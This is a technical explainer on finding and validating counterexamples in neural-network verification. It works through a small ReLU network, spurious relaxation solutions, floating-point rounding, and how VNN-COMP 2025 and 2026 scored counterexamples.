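| 100 | 3/4 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 | 9/48 |
| 101 | 1 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 5/4 and x1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 | 7/48 |
| 010 | 3/4 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ −x2 ≤ 1 | 9/48 |
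| 011 | 1 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 5/4 and x1 ≤ −x2 ≤ 1 | 7/48 |

The six pieces join into one bent band, where z1 + z2 lies between 3/4 and 5/4. It covers 3/16 of the square. A solver that stops at the pattern 110 has found only about 15% of the band. Some tools can continue until they find all of it; according to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier NNV can use its exact analysis to construct and display the complete set of violating inputs.

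### Choosing a counterexample

Without an objective, a linear-programming solver returns the first feasible point it finds. An objective lets the user choose the kind of counterexample, such as the worst violation or the one nearest to a reference input.

To find the worst violation of query B, the solver maximises y. In the cell of pattern 110, the maximum is 1, which y reaches along the whole side x1 = 1/2. The maximum is also 1 in the other five violating cells, so the solver gets the same value whichever of the six it examines.

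The nearest counterexample does depend on the cell. Take (0, 1/2) as the reference input, where the network outputs 1/2, and measure distance by the larger of the changes to x1 and x2. This distance is not a linear function, but the solver can minimise a new variable d subject to

−d ≤ x1 ≤ d and −d ≤ x2 − 1/2 ≤ d.

In the cell of 110, x1 must be at least 3/8, so the smallest possible d is 3/8, attained for example at (3/8, 1/4). In the cell of 100, the violation requires only x1 + x2 ≥ 3/4, and (1/8, 5/8) satisfies this with d = 1/8. A user who stopped after the first cell would overestimate the distance to the nearest counterexample by a factor of three.

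The solver can find the best point overall by using the general form of branch and bound that Bunel and colleagues describe. It discards any part of the problem whose relaxation cannot improve on the best value found so far, and stops when the remaining gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

Here, once the solver has found a counterexample at d = 1/8, three more linear programs are enough to show that none is closer. If the second ReLU is active, then x1 ≥ x2 and d is at least 1/4, which rules out four patterns. If the first is inactive, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and d is again at least 1/4. That leaves 101, where x1 + x2 ≥ 1 also gives d ≥ 1/4. The property y < 3/4 therefore holds at every input whose distance from (0, 1/2) is less than 1/8.

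Unless the reference input is itself a violation, the nearest counterexample lies on the edge of the violating set. Here that point is (1/8, 5/8), where y is exactly at the threshold of 3/4, so even a tiny calculation error could make it no longer count as a violation. But the worst violation exceeds the threshold by 1/4.

### Spurious candidates

When a solver leaves some ReLUs open, its linear program relaxes them, and the solution may contain values that the network cannot produce. Such a solution is called a spurious candidate.

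At the root of the search for query C, which asks for y ≤ −1/2, all three ReLUs are open. Minimising y over the relaxation gives −3/2, for instance at the input (1, 0). The table compares this solution with the values from a run of the network on the same input:

| | s1 | z1 | s2 | z2 | s3 | z3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution of the relaxation | 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 2 | 9/4 | −3/2 |
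| Run of the network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three ReLU equations fail in the first row. The first two ReLUs have pre-activation 1 but output 3/2, and the third has pre-activation 2 but outputs 9/4. Each pair of pre-activation and output lies inside its triangle but off the ReLU's graph.

A complete solution counts as a counterexample only if it satisfies every ReLU equation as well as the linear constraints. Reluplex, the algorithm by Katz and colleagues, returns SAT only when this condition holds. In their two-ReLU example, ordinary simplex would stop after the first pivot and report a solution with x = 0 and y = 1/2, although the network outputs 0 for that input.

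In a simpler test that also accepts more counterexamples, the solver keeps only the input, runs the network on it, and checks the region and the specification. The run computes each z as max(0, s), so every ReLU equation holds automatically. For an ACAS Xu network, the run takes about 13,000 multiplications, which is negligible compared with solving a linear program with hundreds of variables.

Even when a solution violates the ReLU equations, the forward run can show that its input is a genuine counterexample. At the root of query B, the relaxation allows z1 = z2 = 1/2 and z3 = 0 at many different inputs, which gives y = 1. One of these inputs is (0, 0), where the network outputs 0, so the candidate is spurious. Another is (0.4, 0). The hidden values are wrong there too, since z1 and z2 should be 0.4, but the network outputs 0.8, so the input is a genuine counterexample.

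If the forward run fails, the query remains undecided, because some other input may violate the specification. The solver can still use the failed solution to choose its next split. If it splits on a ReLU whose equation the solution breaks, neither half contains that solution. In the example for query C, making the third ReLU active forces z3 = s3, and making it inactive forces s3 ≤ 0. Both constraints exclude the pair (2, 9/4). Splitting on a ReLU whose equation already holds would leave the solution in at least one half.

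The search for query C finds two more spurious candidates, at (1, 0) and (1, 1), before all remaining partial patterns are infeasible. The network outputs 0 at both points.

### Counterexamples with open phases

A solver can find a real counterexample before it has fixed every phase, as Reluplex did in the two-ReLU example. Many current tools search for counterexamples without using phases. SuperSimple uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input a small step towards a violation and returns it to the region if it leaves. SobolBox, another entrant in the 2026 competition, samples points spread evenly over the region, then improves the most promising ones by numerical optimisation. These methods treat the network as a function to evaluate, so they return an input but no pattern.

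Running the network on the input gives the missing pattern. For x = 1/2 in the two-ReLU network, the pre-activations are 1/2 and −1/2, so the pattern is 10. The user can then compute the violating polyhedron as if the solver had set every phase.

### Exact and floating-point arithmetic

So far we have assumed that a forward run gives the network's exact output. In practice, both the solver and the run usually round their numbers. Rounding hardly matters for an input well inside the violating set. At (0.4, 0), the output of query B exceeds its threshold by 0.05, while errors in 64-bit arithmetic on a network this small are around 10⁻¹⁶.

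For the query y ≥ 1, the violating inputs form a bent line of zero area, because the output reaches 1 only where z1 + z2 = 1. On one side of the line z1 + z2 is less than 1, and on the other the third ReLU becomes active and reduces the output below 1.

The point (3/10, 7/10) lies on this line. In exact arithmetic, s1 = 1, s2 is negative, and y = 1, so the point is a counterexample. But binary floating-point numbers cannot represent 3/10 or 7/10 exactly. The nearest 64-bit numbers are both slightly too small, and their exact sum is 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴. If we run the network on these stored numbers in exact arithmetic, y is 1 − 2⁻⁵⁴, and the input narrowly satisfies the property. If we run it in 64-bit arithmetic, the computer rounds the sum to 1, and the input appears to violate the property again.

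To determine which of these answers is right for the real-valued network, a checker can replay the input exactly, treating the stored values as exact fractions and computing the output without rounding. If the input narrowly fails, the solver may still be able to repair it by reading off the pattern and solving that pattern's linear program exactly. For the pattern 100, this could give (1/4, 3/4), which has an exact binary representation and produces y = 1.

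The opposite approach is to verify the floating-point program, since that is what runs on the aircraft or the phone. Then (0.3, 0.7) is a violation because the program outputs 1. But another program for the same network may add the numbers in a different order and round differently, so whether a borderline input counts as a violation can depend on the software.

Reluplex uses double-precision arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of pivots. Every 5,000 pivots, the program substitutes the current values into the original equations and adds up the discrepancies. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the current equations from the original ones in a short series of pivots. Most of the experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues say that these measures increase confidence in the answers but do not guarantee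 that they are correct.

### The competition's rules for counterexamples

The annual verification competition has to judge thousands of counterexamples, often for queries whose correct answer is unknown. If two tools disagree, the tool that answered SAT has to prove it. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 ignored all the outputs that tools submitted with their counterexamples and recomputed them from the inputs with ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some files omitted the output or gave one that differed from the organisers' own calculation.

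The 2026 competition kept this practice but changed how it treats rounding errors. In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the specification's constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that loosening the constraints this way can turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one, so one tool could prove the property, another could return a counterexample to the looser version, and both answers could count as correct.

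The three-ReLU network shows how this can happen. Suppose the query is y ≥ 1.00005. The output never exceeds 1, so the correct answer is UNSAT. But the input (1/2, 0) gives y = 1, which meets the condition to within 10⁻⁴. Loosening the input region has a similar effect. The output is never negative on the square, so the query y ≤ −0.0001 is UNSAT. But at (1.0001, 0), just outside the square, the output is −0.0002, which satisfies the query.

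In 2026 the input had to lie in the region exactly. The organisers then computed the output on a CPU with fixed versions of the software, including ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, and classified the counterexample as follows:

| Input | Recomputed output | Points | Can it refute another tool's UNSAT answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the region | violates the specification | 10 | yes |
| in the region | violates it only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ | 10 | no |
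| in the region | does not violate it even with the tolerance | −150 | no |
| outside the region | any | −150 | no |

Under these rules, (1.0001, 0) is invalid. A tool that returns (1/2, 0) for the query y ≥ 1.00005 still earns full points, and so does a tool that correctly answers UNSAT, even though the two answers contradict each other. But a tool with a correct proof can no longer lose 150 points because another tool returned a borderline counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because ONNX Runtime may round the output of a mathematically valid counterexample to the wrong side of the threshold.

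Using a fixed version of the software makes the verdicts reproducible but not exact. Suppose a query's region contained only the stored 64-bit version of (0.3, 0.7), and the violation were y ≥ 1. The correct answer for the real-valued network is UNSAT. But a 64-bit reference run would produce y = 1 and accept the input even with zero tolerance, so a tool that correctly answered UNSAT would lose 150 points.

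The published totals do not show how many counterexamples were invalid. Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 results in the regular track that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. That count can also include false UNSAT answers, and it excludes borderline counterexamples, which earned points.

One tool, Agate, received 955 of the 1,135 penalties. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug that made counterexamples invalid when they were processed after the search. The penalty counts fit this explanation. On the SafeNLP text classifiers, Agate received 661 penalties, and the best tools found 662 counterexamples. On ACAS Xu, it received 46 penalties, and there were 47 counterexamples to find. Agate had probably found violating inputs for most of these queries and then corrupted them, which made its SAT answers useless.

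NeuralSAT had the next highest total, 94 penalties, 86 of them on SafeNLP. Without those 86, it would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT and taken third place.

The sat_relu benchmark, which encodes 3-SAT formulas, is an extreme test of precision because a violation requires every input to be exactly 0 or 1. Each violating polyhedron is therefore a single point, and a numerical search that stops slightly short of it has not found an exact counterexample. SobolBox has a mode for such problems that rounds its samples to 0s and 1s. It found counterexamples for 49 of the 50 satisfiable formulas and received no penalties on this benchmark.

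Counterexamples also expose wrong proofs. If a tool wrongly returns UNSAT and nobody can produce a violating input, the organisers may never notice. The developers of α,β-CROWN therefore contributed SoundnessBench, in which some queries have deliberately hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard gradient searches. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples on this benchmark and Vibecheck found 39, while no other tool found more than 14.

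### Violations that may be acceptable

Even a counterexample confirmed by exact replay shows only that the network does not meet the specification, and the specification may need changing instead of the network.

Property 2 of ACAS Xu, for example, requires that if the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which marks the worst of the five advisories. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks for which Katz and colleagues report a result, taking about 39 minutes per network on average. But they also report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable. Each network handles one previous advisory and has a strong bias towards repeating it, so if that advisory was a turn, the network may continue to recommend turning even when the intruder is far away.

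The same problem can arise with image classifiers. A robustness query usually allows every change up to a certain size, whether or not the changed picture would still look the same to a person. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues call a counterexample a "false positive" if it violates the formal robustness property but a domain expert might not consider it a violation. Running the network on such an input confirms the formal violation, unlike with a spurious candidate, so deciding whether it matters requires knowledge of the application.
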